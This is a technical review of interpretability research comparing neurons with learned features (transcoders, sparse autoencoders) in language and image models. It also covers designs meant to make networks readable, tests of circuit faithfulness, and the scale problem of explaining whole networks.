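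In some cases, transcoders and neurons lead to the same explanation. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. The transcoders contained features matching these neurons, and removing the features' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. In another case, the transcoder made the explanation clearer. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons each, and one of these features responds specifically to red.

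### Strong activations, weak activations and word pairs

To compare how coherent neurons and transcoder features are, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which unit a new passage belonged to. When the passages came from the units' strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When they came from the whole range of recorded activations, neurons' scores fell noticeably more than transcoder features' scores.

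The result for the strongest activations needs some caution, because annotators had also found patterns in the top sentences for random directions in BERT. It is more convincing when combined with the circuit experiments, in which changing neurons' activations changed the model's answers. The result for the full range of activations supports the older view of neurons. A neuron's weaker activations tend to form several clusters, each of which is coherent, but a reader sees a mixture when they are shown together.

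How much that mixture matters depends on whether the model uses the weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neuron activations for each token. Without correction, this badly distorted the output of Gemma 3 4B's blocks. After they trained a simple linear correction for each block, the model's predictions were closer to the original than when transcoders replaced the blocks, though the transcoders reproduced the blocks' outputs more accurately. The comparison of predictions favored the neurons somewhat, because part of the correction's training objective was to match the original model's predictions. Still, the strongest activations seem to carry most of the information needed for the model's predictions.

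Neurons also beat transcoder features on most of 113 tasks, such as recognising sentiment, toxic language or computer code. For each task, the researchers chose the single unit that best separated the two kinds of text. Across nine model-transcoder pairs, neurons were clearly better on 70 to 87 tasks and transcoder features on 6 to 18. These scores measure whether a unit's activation correlates with a concept, which doesn't establish that the unit represents it.

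Common word pairs exposed the difference. The researchers collected 1,500 pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and looked in the first six layers for the unit that best separated texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of its words. Small groups of neurons were very good at this. Their average score was about 0.99, meaning that a text with the pair ranked above one without it about 99% of the time. But when the researchers looked at the passage that activated the best single unit most strongly, they got very different results:

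| Model | Units | How often the top passage contained the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Transcoder features | 21.7% |

In these models, almost no neuron is reserved for a particular word pair. A neuron can help detect "social security" while responding even more strongly to something else. There are also far more common word pairs than neurons in a layer, so a longer list of features should help most with word pairs. The training method also matters. For Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder reached only 2.6%, and the 21.7% came from a version trained to work with shorter lists of its features as well as the full list.

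Having more neurons also seems to help. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits each MLP block into many smaller ones and sends each token through only a few of them. The figure for neurons in those smaller blocks was 20.1%, close to the figure for the better Qwen transcoder.

For dense language models, the choice between neurons and features therefore depends on the layer and the question. Neurons are a reasonable starting point in later layers, for broad concepts, and for finding what drives a particular answer. Transcoders are more useful in early layers, where fewer of their active features match neurons, and for specific patterns such as word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, mostly on English text. They relied on automated measures of interpretability, and people might judge the same neurons and features differently.

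### Tests on image models

The evidence for image models is weaker, because the InceptionV1 examples show what autoencoders can find but not how often the learned features are easier to interpret than neurons. A direct test could sample random neurons and features from the same layer and give people the task that Zimmermann and colleagues used, with both weak and strong activations. Recent studies have concentrated on learned features instead. For example, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) examines how well people can interpret the features of several vision models, and uses autoencoders specifically to avoid polysemantic neurons.

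Klotz and colleagues tested whether learned features in two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, match concepts that people had labelled. Because of feature splitting, they allowed several features together to represent one concept. They also made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one respect, such as the same bird with a plain belly and with a striped one. If a feature represents stripes, it should be active only for the striped bird.

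Autoencoders with more features matched the labels better, but their features tended to respond less reliably to the changes in the images. Part of the better match is chance, since more features provide more candidates for each label. Even an untrained autoencoder with random weights matches more labels when it has more features, so Klotz and colleagues subtract its score when they compare sizes. They found that moderate sizes worked best overall. Several existing measures couldn't reliably tell trained autoencoders from untrained ones, so those measures are poor evidence that features are better than neurons.

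Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the automated test for language-model neurons to images. They had a model caption every patch of a photograph, and a language model then used the captions to describe a feature and predict its activations. They also checked their approach in a study with human participants.

They compared the resulting scores with the usual measures of an autoencoder's quality, including how accurately it rebuilds activations, how few features are active and how similar each feature's photographs are. None of these measures correlated with the new scores or with one another. An autoencoder can therefore be accurate and sparse without having features that are easy to describe, and the result of a comparison with neurons could depend on the measure. Even agreement with human labels is a disputed standard. Klotz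 and colleagues define interpretability as alignment with concepts that people recognise, but *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports that alignment with labelled concepts and interpretability do not always go together.

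## Can networks be designed with readable filters and neurons?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders help researchers interpret a trained network without changing it. Another approach changes the network's design or training so that its own filters, neurons or weights are easier to read. Several designs have made one part of a network easier to read, but they often made another part harder to read or needed far more neurons or computation.

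### Filters with a single channel

A depthwise filter has only one slice because it applies to only one input channel, whereas an ordinary filter in a deep layer has a slice for each of hundreds of channels. A layer with 384 channels has 384 depthwise filters, and each turns one input channel into one output channel. A separate step, the pointwise convolution, then mixes the channels by computing weighted sums across them at every position.

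An ordinary layer with k×k filters and C channels in and out has k²C² weights, while the two-step version has k²C + C². For 7×7 filters and 384 channels, that is about 7.2 million weights compared with 166,272. The design saves a lot of computation and lets anyone print a depthwise filter as a small grey image, however deep its layer is. ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier, uses 7×7 depthwise filters, which are large enough to show a pattern.

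*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) reports that when Babaiee and colleagues clustered millions of trained depthwise filters, most fell into a few shapes. These resemble a Gaussian, which is a round blob that fades away from its centre, and its derivatives, which are positive on one side and negative on the other. The same shapes appeared at every depth, in networks with different designs and training data.

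Babaiee and colleagues tested how many filter shapes a network needs. They used an autoencoder to compress each 7×7 filter into a single number, and took candidate shapes from across that number's range. They replaced every depthwise filter in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the closest candidate, scaled and shifted to fit, then removed the least important candidates one by one. Accuracy held steady until eight were left, which they called the "master key filters".

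Lindeberg and colleagues replaced the eight learned shapes with idealized ones defined by formulas. The table shows how many of the network's 6,624 depthwise filters each kind of shape replaces.

| Kind of shape | What it does to its channel | Filters |
|---|---|---|
| Blob (one shape) | Blurs it | 4,176 |
| Sharpener (one shape) | Exaggerates differences between a point and its surroundings | 915 |
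| Centred edge (two shapes) | Compares the two sides of a point | 859 |
| Off-centre edge (four shapes) | Compares a point with its neighbour on one side | 674 |

Almost two thirds of the filters are blobs. The idealized blob that best fits the learned one has about half of its total weight on the central pixel, so these filters blur their channels only slightly.

The researchers then trained the network with the eight shapes fixed and compared its accuracy on ImageNet with that of the ordinary version:

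| Depthwise filters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned freely | 82.79% |
| Eight learned shapes, fixed | 82.70% |
| Eight idealized shapes, fixed | 82.55% |
| Eight idealized shapes with adjustable widths | 82.61% |
| Eight idealized shapes put into a trained network without retraining | 65.70% |

Fixing the shapes lowers accuracy by at most a quarter of a percentage point if the other weights can adapt to them. But Lindeberg and colleagues chose the shape for each position by matching that position to a fully trained network, and they also started the other weights from a pretrained network. Eight shapes are therefore enough when the right position for each is already known, and the experiment doesn't test whether an arbitrary arrangement would work.

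### Unreadable channel mixing

In the third of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's four stages, each block has 384 channels. After the depthwise filters, one pointwise layer expands the 384 channels to 1,536 neurons, and another reduces these to 384 channels.

```
depthwise filters     384 × 7 × 7   =    18,816
expansion             384 × 1,536   =   589,824
reduction           1,536 × 384     =   589,824
readable share     18,816 / 1,198,464  =  1.6%
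```

Across all 18 blocks, the depthwise filters make up about 1.2% of these weights. The other weights have no spatial pattern. Each of the 1,536 neurons has 384 weights, one for each channel, and the channels have no labels.

Without those labels, we can learn little even from the readable weights. If the same eight shapes are enough for all of ImageNet's thousand classes, most of the information that distinguishes a cat from a car must be in the weights that mix the channels.

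The usefulness of the off-centre edge filters depends on how the pointwise layer mixes their outputs. Suppose three neighbouring values in a channel are 1, 2 and 6. The difference on the left of the middle value is 1, and the difference on the right is 4. Their average, 2.5, measures the overall slope, and subtracting the left difference from the right gives 3, which measures the change in slope. Combining two simple filters could therefore produce more complex ones. In a real network, however, the two filters apply to different channels, so the pointwise layer might add a left edge in one unnamed channel to a right edge in another. Lindeberg and colleagues warn that their account of such combinations applies only to the filters as a population.

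Depthwise filters don't seem to make a network's neurons easier to interpret either. Zimmermann and colleagues found neurons in ConvNeXt, which uses depthwise filters, somewhat harder to interpret than neurons in InceptionV1, which uses ordinary filters.

### One object part per filter

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Zhang, Wu and Zhu tried to make a filter's activations readable instead of its weights. They trained each filter in the last convolutional layers to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a bird's head, without labels for the parts.

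A filter's output is a grid of activations, and Zhang and colleagues added a term to the training objective that compares this grid with a set of templates. For every position in the grid, there is a template with its peak there. On an 8×8 grid, the template's values fall with distance from the peak as follows, apart from a constant factor:

```
steps from the peak     0     1     2     3     4 or more
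template value          1    0.5    0   -0.5      -1
```

One more template is negative everywhere, for images in which the filter should be inactive. If X stands for the filter's grids and T for the templates, the added term is

loss = −MI(X; T)

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The loss is low when each grid clearly fits one template. It is higher if the filter responds to several kinds of animal, or in several places in the same image. Training assigns each filter to whichever category activates it most.

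The network also multiplies each grid by the template centred on its highest activation and sets negative results to zero. On the 8×8 grid, this keeps only the values at the peak and the four positions next to it. The network therefore limits each filter to a single active region even before training.

To measure the result, Zhang and colleagues adapted the overlap score from Network Dissection. A filter matches a part in an image if its marked region and the labelled part have an intersection over union above 0.2, compared with 0.04 in the original method. The filter's score is the share of images in which it matches its best part. These are the averages for networks that each learned to recognise one of six animals:

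| Network | Ordinary training | Part-based training |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 |

Some of this gain may come from the masking, since trimming the activations to a compact region could improve the overlap without changing what the filter has learned. Another test avoids this problem by using only the position of the highest activation, which the mask doesn't move. If a filter detects a shoulder, its peak should stay at about the same distance from the animal's head in every image. In VGG-16, across 30 kinds of animal, this distance varied less with part-based training (8.5% of the image's diagonal) than with ordinary training (14.4%).

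The effect on accuracy depended on the task. For VGG-16 networks that had to recognise a single animal, accuracy on one dataset fell from 98.66% to 95.39%, so errors more than tripled. When the network had to choose among six animals, accuracy rose from 89.71% to 91.60%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear filters early in training make later learning easier. Their modified networks also had an extra convolutional layer, which may have helped.

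Six animals is a small number, and the method ties every filter to one category. In a network with hundreds of classes, useful neurons such as snow detectors help identify many of them, and Leavitt and Morcos found that even a small reward for class selectivity lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues left filters for shared parts to future work. They also didn't test residual networks, because the shortcuts mix the patterns of different filters in one grid. Their training leaves the filters' weights as hard to read as before, so someone may learn that a filter detects heads but not how it detects them.

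### Activation functions that favour single neurons

In language models, a change of activation function can encourage features to line up with neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with one they call SoLU. If xᵢ is the total of neuron i, then

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The fraction is larger for neurons with higher totals and adds up to 1 over the layer, so a strongly active neuron suppresses the others. Here are two made-up features in a layer of four neurons:

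```
                     totals          after SoLU
on one neuron     (4, 0, 0, 0)    (3.79, 0, 0, 0)
on four neurons   (2, 2, 2, 2)    (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)
```

As vectors, both lists of totals have a length of 4. SoLU hardly shortens the first but reduces the second to a length of 1. During training, this difference favors putting a feature on its own neuron.

*Softmax Linear Units* reports randomized tests in which judges looked briefly at neurons without knowing which model they came from. The share of neurons they could match to a recognisable concept rose from roughly 30–40% to 40–60% with SoLU, depending on the size of the model.

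On its own, the new function made the models' predictions worse. Adding layer normalization after it restored their performance, but normalization can also undo the suppression:

```
totals                       (0.2, 0.2, -0.2, -0.2)
after SoLU                   (0.06, 0.06, -0.04, -0.04)
after layer normalization    (1, 1, -1, -1)
```

When no neuron is strongly active, a faint pattern spread over all four neurons comes out at full strength. Barez and colleagues call this "smuggling", because neurons with suppressed activations can still carry many features at once. Elhage and colleagues had warned that SoLU might make some features easier to read by hiding others. A person who looked only at a neuron's strongest activations would miss the hidden features, so the blinded tests may overstate how much of the network became readable.

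### A strict limit on active neurons

*Sparse Transformer* sets all but the most active neurons in each MLP block to exactly zero, so weak activations cannot carry hidden information. In the main model, only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each block can be active at each token. The model is small, with five layers, and was trained on simple children's stories.

Short descriptions of this model's neurons predicted with 86.6% accuracy whether they were active, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises, or the moral at the end of a story.

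The price is a larger number of neurons. The equally good ordinary model has 1,024 per block, an eighth as many. From 35 models with different settings, the researchers fitted a formula for the prediction loss:

loss ≈ 1.70 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the number of neurons per block divided by the width of the residual stream, and K is the number of those neurons that can be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the block about 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. But widening the block also leaves more neurons almost never active. With K at 8, the share was 3.5% of 8,192 neurons, and doubling the width raised it to 22.9%.

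The researchers then trained a smaller, ordinary block of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse blocks, and polysemantic neurons returned. A typical neuron in the ordinary block got 80% of its activity from about 150 of the sparse neurons. One combined cues for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. This is good evidence that squeezing many features into fewer neurons can make the neurons polysemantic. The features came from real text, unlike those in earlier toy experiments.

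A network with readable neurons can also be used to test methods for finding features. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the same block and compared the directions each one learned with the neurons' output vectors. The average cosine similarity to the closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. Both methods recovered the neurons only approximately, even with as many features as there were neurons.

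Most neurons in this model respond to surface patterns and simple story conventions. The model is too small to show whether neurons for abstract reasoning would be as easy to describe.

### Connections drawn as curves

Instead of changing the neurons, a designer can change the connections between them. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection has a learned curve instead of a single weight, and a neuron only adds up the results:

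y = ψ₁(v₁) + ψ₂(v₂) + …

Each curve ψᵢ depends on one input, so a person can plot it and sometimes replace it with a formula. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have rediscovered known physics equations this way. These networks take more computation to train than ordinary ones, and nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the scale of large language models. A plotted curve, like a printed depthwise filter, means little if nobody knows what its input represents.

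### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reduced the number of connections instead. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. According to *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, this is a simple way to ensure that a model has no interference weights, such as the useless connection from "IN" to "utions".

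It also leaves far fewer weights to examine. In one such model, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron that is active mostly on numbers. The neuron has nine non-zero input weights, compared with 2,304 weights in a filter of AlexNet's third layer. Their automated method produced a separate description for each of the nine weights, several of which mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits.

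To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on the task.

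One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has nine connections and works in two steps:

1. Two neurons respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

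The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so someone might be able to trace it without knowing the task in advance.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in a hundred give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by putting extra open brackets in a comment beforehand. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on the long lists.

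These successes took a researcher about a day per circuit, and the tasks were chosen because they looked simple. The bracket circuit is much more entangled than the quotation circuit. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and components left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

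### Are the small circuits real?

A small circuit that does a task is not necessarily the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But Drori then gave the search a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95% accuracy, though the model had no reason to learn this rule. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", had about ten parts.

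A second experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be a pronoun for the first person named. Every example given to the search paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by using the first name, or by using the second and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must have relied on the first name. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong on these same-gender sentences, and repeating the search from different random starting points produced circuits that behaved completely differently on them.

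Drori set the removed parts to zero instead of to their averages, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The criticism therefore applies less strongly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues found. Their bracket circuit has stronger support because it predicted mistakes that the complete model then made. The circuits in *Sparse Transformer*, which typically have about 12 neurons, also depend on setting other neurons to zero and need the same kind of check. Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examines the effect of sparsity itself, using three separately trained models at each level of sparsity.

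### The cost of sparse weights

In a model of a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models offer a better tradeoff. If a model gets wider while the number of non-zero weights stays the same, its predictions improve and its circuits get smaller.

Computation is the main obstacle. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both for training and for use. They haven't found a way to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

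They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary, dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned translations, called bridges, between the two models' activations at each layer. In the sparse model, they found a channel that records which kind of quotation mark opened a string. When they changed its value from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect.

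## Why does understanding the parts not explain the whole network?

Most of the evidence about readable neurons and weights comes from single neurons, families of similar neurons or small tasks. A whole network contains far more neurons and weights than anyone has examined this way. The last column of the table shows how long one person would need to look at each parameter for one second, without a break.

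| Network | Parameters | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | 6.8 million | 79 days |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 4.4 years |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 1,100 years |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 1 trillion | 32,000 years |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model from Alibaba that anyone can download, uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations from a larger model with a trillion parameters.

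### A trillion paths through five layers

The number of weights understates the work, because a channel affects the output through chains of connections. Suppose a network has five layers of 256 channels. Each pair of neighbouring layers has 256 × 256 = 65,536 connections, or 262,144 in total. A path goes through one channel in each layer, so the number of paths is

256⁵ ≈ 1.1 trillion

A sixth layer would add only 65,536 connections, but it would multiply the number of paths by 256.

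ReLU also switches paths on and off, because a path carries a signal only if every neuron along it is active. If half the channels in each layer are active for one photograph, about 34 billion (128⁵) paths carry a signal. Another photograph activates different channels and so uses different paths. The same change can therefore have opposite effects on two photographs. In the boundary detectors, for example, adding fine texture on the left can either raise or lower the activation.

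Nobody has to examine a trillion paths if the channels in between have clear meanings. Once someone has explained how a channel detects curves, they can use the label "curve" to explain the next layer, so the work grows with the 262,144 connections rather than the number of paths. Polysemantic neurons remove much of this saving, because one weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 connections between meanings. Zimmermann and colleagues found that larger vision models don't reliably have clearer neurons.

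### Many small weights

Reading a network would also be easier if a few strong connections explained most of what each neuron does. We can't tell whether they do from the sizes of the weights alone. Suppose a filter has 2,304 weights, like those in AlexNet's third layer, and every input is 1. Ten of the weights are 1, and the other 2,294 are each 0.05 or −0.05. The ten large weights add 10 to the filter's output, while the others together add anything from −114.7 to 114.7, depending on their signs.

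```
ten large weights                        10
small weights with random signs          typically about 2.4 or -2.4
small weights that are all positive      114.7
```

If the small weights have random signs, their contributions mostly cancel, and ignoring them gives an error of about a quarter. If they are all positive, they contribute more than eleven times as much as the large weights. Training adjusts all the weights together, so the small ones may not cancel.

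*Visualizing Weights* suggests that polysemantic neurons are a reason not to ignore small weights, because an important part of the explanation could depend on those weights. Even the curve detectors have many smaller weights that Olah and colleagues could not explain.

To measure what a proposed circuit leaves out, researchers ablate everything outside it and usually record how much the model's loss (its average prediction error) rises. But the explanation can have a large gap even when the loss rises only slightly.

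Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that a sparse autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and raise the loss only slightly. When researchers replaced one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually became about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth of the computation. The rise in loss had looked modest because the last improvements in a model's loss take the most computation.

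An average can also hide severe damage to rare cases, as it did when Zhou and colleagues removed single neurons from a scene classifier.

### Does each task have its own circuit?

A circuit can pass an ablation test and still be a poor explanation of a task. It might change from one example to the next, or consist of parts the model needs for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for both problems in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, working out which person a sentence refers to, and two sets of school science questions.

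For each task, they scored how much every unit contributed to the answer in each of 1,000 examples. The top 10% of units formed that example's circuit, and the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with single MLP neurons.

| | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units in a model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
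| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The last row shows how much more accuracy drops when a task's own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed. For example, if removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 50 percentage points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 20 on average, the extra damage is 30 points. For heads and blocks, it made almost no difference which task's circuit the researchers removed.

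For most tasks, removing the circuit of heads and blocks harmed performance more than removing the same number of other heads and blocks at random. But the circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits share 17 components, and 14 of these are whole MLP blocks with thousands of neurons each. Knowing that such a block belongs to the addition circuit does little to explain how the model adds. The addition circuit did have some components that no other circuit shared, and removing them reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

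Neuron circuits have the opposite problem, because they vary widely between examples of the same task. Each example's circuit contains 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, of which only about 900 to 1,400 typically belong to the task's circuit. Some of this variation makes sense, since two science questions can require different facts. Selecting a fixed 10% of neurons also includes many unimportant ones, but neurons remained much less consistent than heads and blocks at every quota from 1% to 30%. Narrow tasks may have more stable circuits. For example, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in a few sentence patterns.

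Li and Subramani tested learned features in only one model, Gemma 2 2B, and found that the features didn't solve the problem. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific to their tasks as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

The components included in a circuit also depend heavily on the scoring method. Li and Subramani compared RelP with a method based on Integrated Gradients. Both gave the same contrast between neurons and larger components, but they often chose different units. For the same task, only 23% of the heads and blocks that either method selected appeared in both circuits. Circuits for two different tasks had 56% in common when both were scored with the Integrated Gradients method, so a published circuit may reflect the method more than the task.

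### Groups of neurons behind recurring behaviours

People can't study large language models at the pace of the work on InceptionV1, which took thousands of hours for a network with about 10,000 neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. At one hour per neuron, one person would need about 230 working years to label them, and would still have to explain the connections between them.

Shilov and colleagues automated the search for groups of neurons in this model. They didn't choose the tasks in advance, but looked for neurons that repeatedly matter together in ordinary text:

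1. Run the model on 10 million passages. At the end of each one, multiply every neuron's activation by the gradient of the most likely next token's log-probability, and keep the five neurons with the largest results in each layer.
2. Link two neurons if they appear together among these top neurons much more often than chance predicts.
3. Use a standard algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups. Repeat this at six levels of detail, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
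4. Test the groups on another 10 million passages.

The second step corrects for neurons that are important almost everywhere. Suppose two neurons are each among the top neurons in 1% of passages. By chance, they should appear together in about 1,000 of the 10 million passages. The researchers required a count eight standard deviations above this, or about 1,250.

In the final test, a group of neurons must be both necessary and sufficient for the model's prediction. Removing the group must change the prediction substantially, and keeping it must preserve the prediction even when the researchers remove the other neurons in the same layers, except for a few that matter for almost any text.

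The search found thousands of groups of neurons. One group of nine helps the model choose between "is" and "are" after "there", and a group of seven helps it copy a file name from earlier in the text. A group of 42 helps it multiply, including when it converts kilometres to miles.

For 10.3% of the test passages, at least one group explained what the MLP neurons contribute in at least one layer, compared with 3% for random groups. The groups explained four or more layers for 8.7% of passages, and twelve or more for 3.3%. These explanations are partial because the rest of the model runs normally during the test.

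The behaviours are also mostly simple. A language model sorted some of the groups by function, and the largest category was common phrases such as "each other". Retrieval and computation accounted for only 2.9% of the passages that the sorted groups explain. The roughly 90% of all test passages that remain unexplained may not depend on small groups at all, or they may depend on groups that the method missed, since it examines only the last token and puts each neuron in only one group at each level of detail.

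Six neurons promote words that start with a vowel after "an". To see how this effect is divided among them, the researchers kept different members of the group and measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones, with 0 meaning no change.

| Neurons kept | Change in the predictions |
|---|---|
| None of the six | 4.56 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| The strongest and one particular other | 0.07 |
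| Any five of the six | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The strongest neuron can produce most of the group's effect alone, but the others can replace it. Other groups behave differently. For example, in the group that copies from earlier text, removing one neuron raised the change from 0.05 to 7.37.

Facts also seem to depend on many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can understand each one even though none of them holds the fact alone.

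### Descriptions written by AI agents

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents, language models that can run experiments, to study neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer, this mixture-of-experts model uses only a few small blocks for each token, with a total of 4,096 neurons. To test how many activations the model needs, the researchers first kept only the 320 strongest and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%.

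They then examined what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use it. Most neurons had either a single function or one that was far more important than the rest. The agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested these in three ways:

- A language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
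- It predicted strong activations token by token. Putting the predictions in place of the removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that the test could repair.
- It wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass. If a neuron responds only to the names of ships, the description "text about the sea" will still distinguish the passages that activate it from random ones. The second test is harder because a vague description won't predict the right tokens, but this test covers only strong activations. The third shows that the description includes something that activates the neuron, but the neuron might also respond to other things. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

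In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) questioned how far the first result applies to other models. They measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep per token to prevent its loss from rising more than 2.9%.

| Family of models | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
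| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, explaining one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model to this standard could involve hundreds of thousands of activations. Selecting neurons by their effect might reduce that number.

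The group also noted that Tigges and colleagues left one block untouched in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because every token passes through it. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, up from 7.8% in the original count.

### Is a complete account a sensible goal?

Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2021 that they wanted to reverse-engineer the detailed computations of language models, as people do with compiled programs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one purpose was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone observes it. That purpose is a strong reason to want a complete account, because tests on ordinary text can miss a computation that runs only in rare situations.

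In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the outlook for interpreting neural networks is much better than most researchers believe. Cammarata, who helped trace the circuits in InceptionV1 and now works at Goodfire, estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata also reports that retraining InceptionV1 with newer design features made 99–100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

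Cammarata now rejects the superposition explanation of InceptionV1's car circuit as well. According to the essay, no later neuron uses the combination of dog detectors that was supposed to store information about cars. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. The figure also counts labelled neurons, and doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the labels together explain.

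Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from complete reverse-engineering. The team now works directly on safety problems and measures its progress on specific tasks, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team had spent much of 2024 improving the scores of sparse autoencoders and learned little in the first half of that year about whether the autoencoders were useful.

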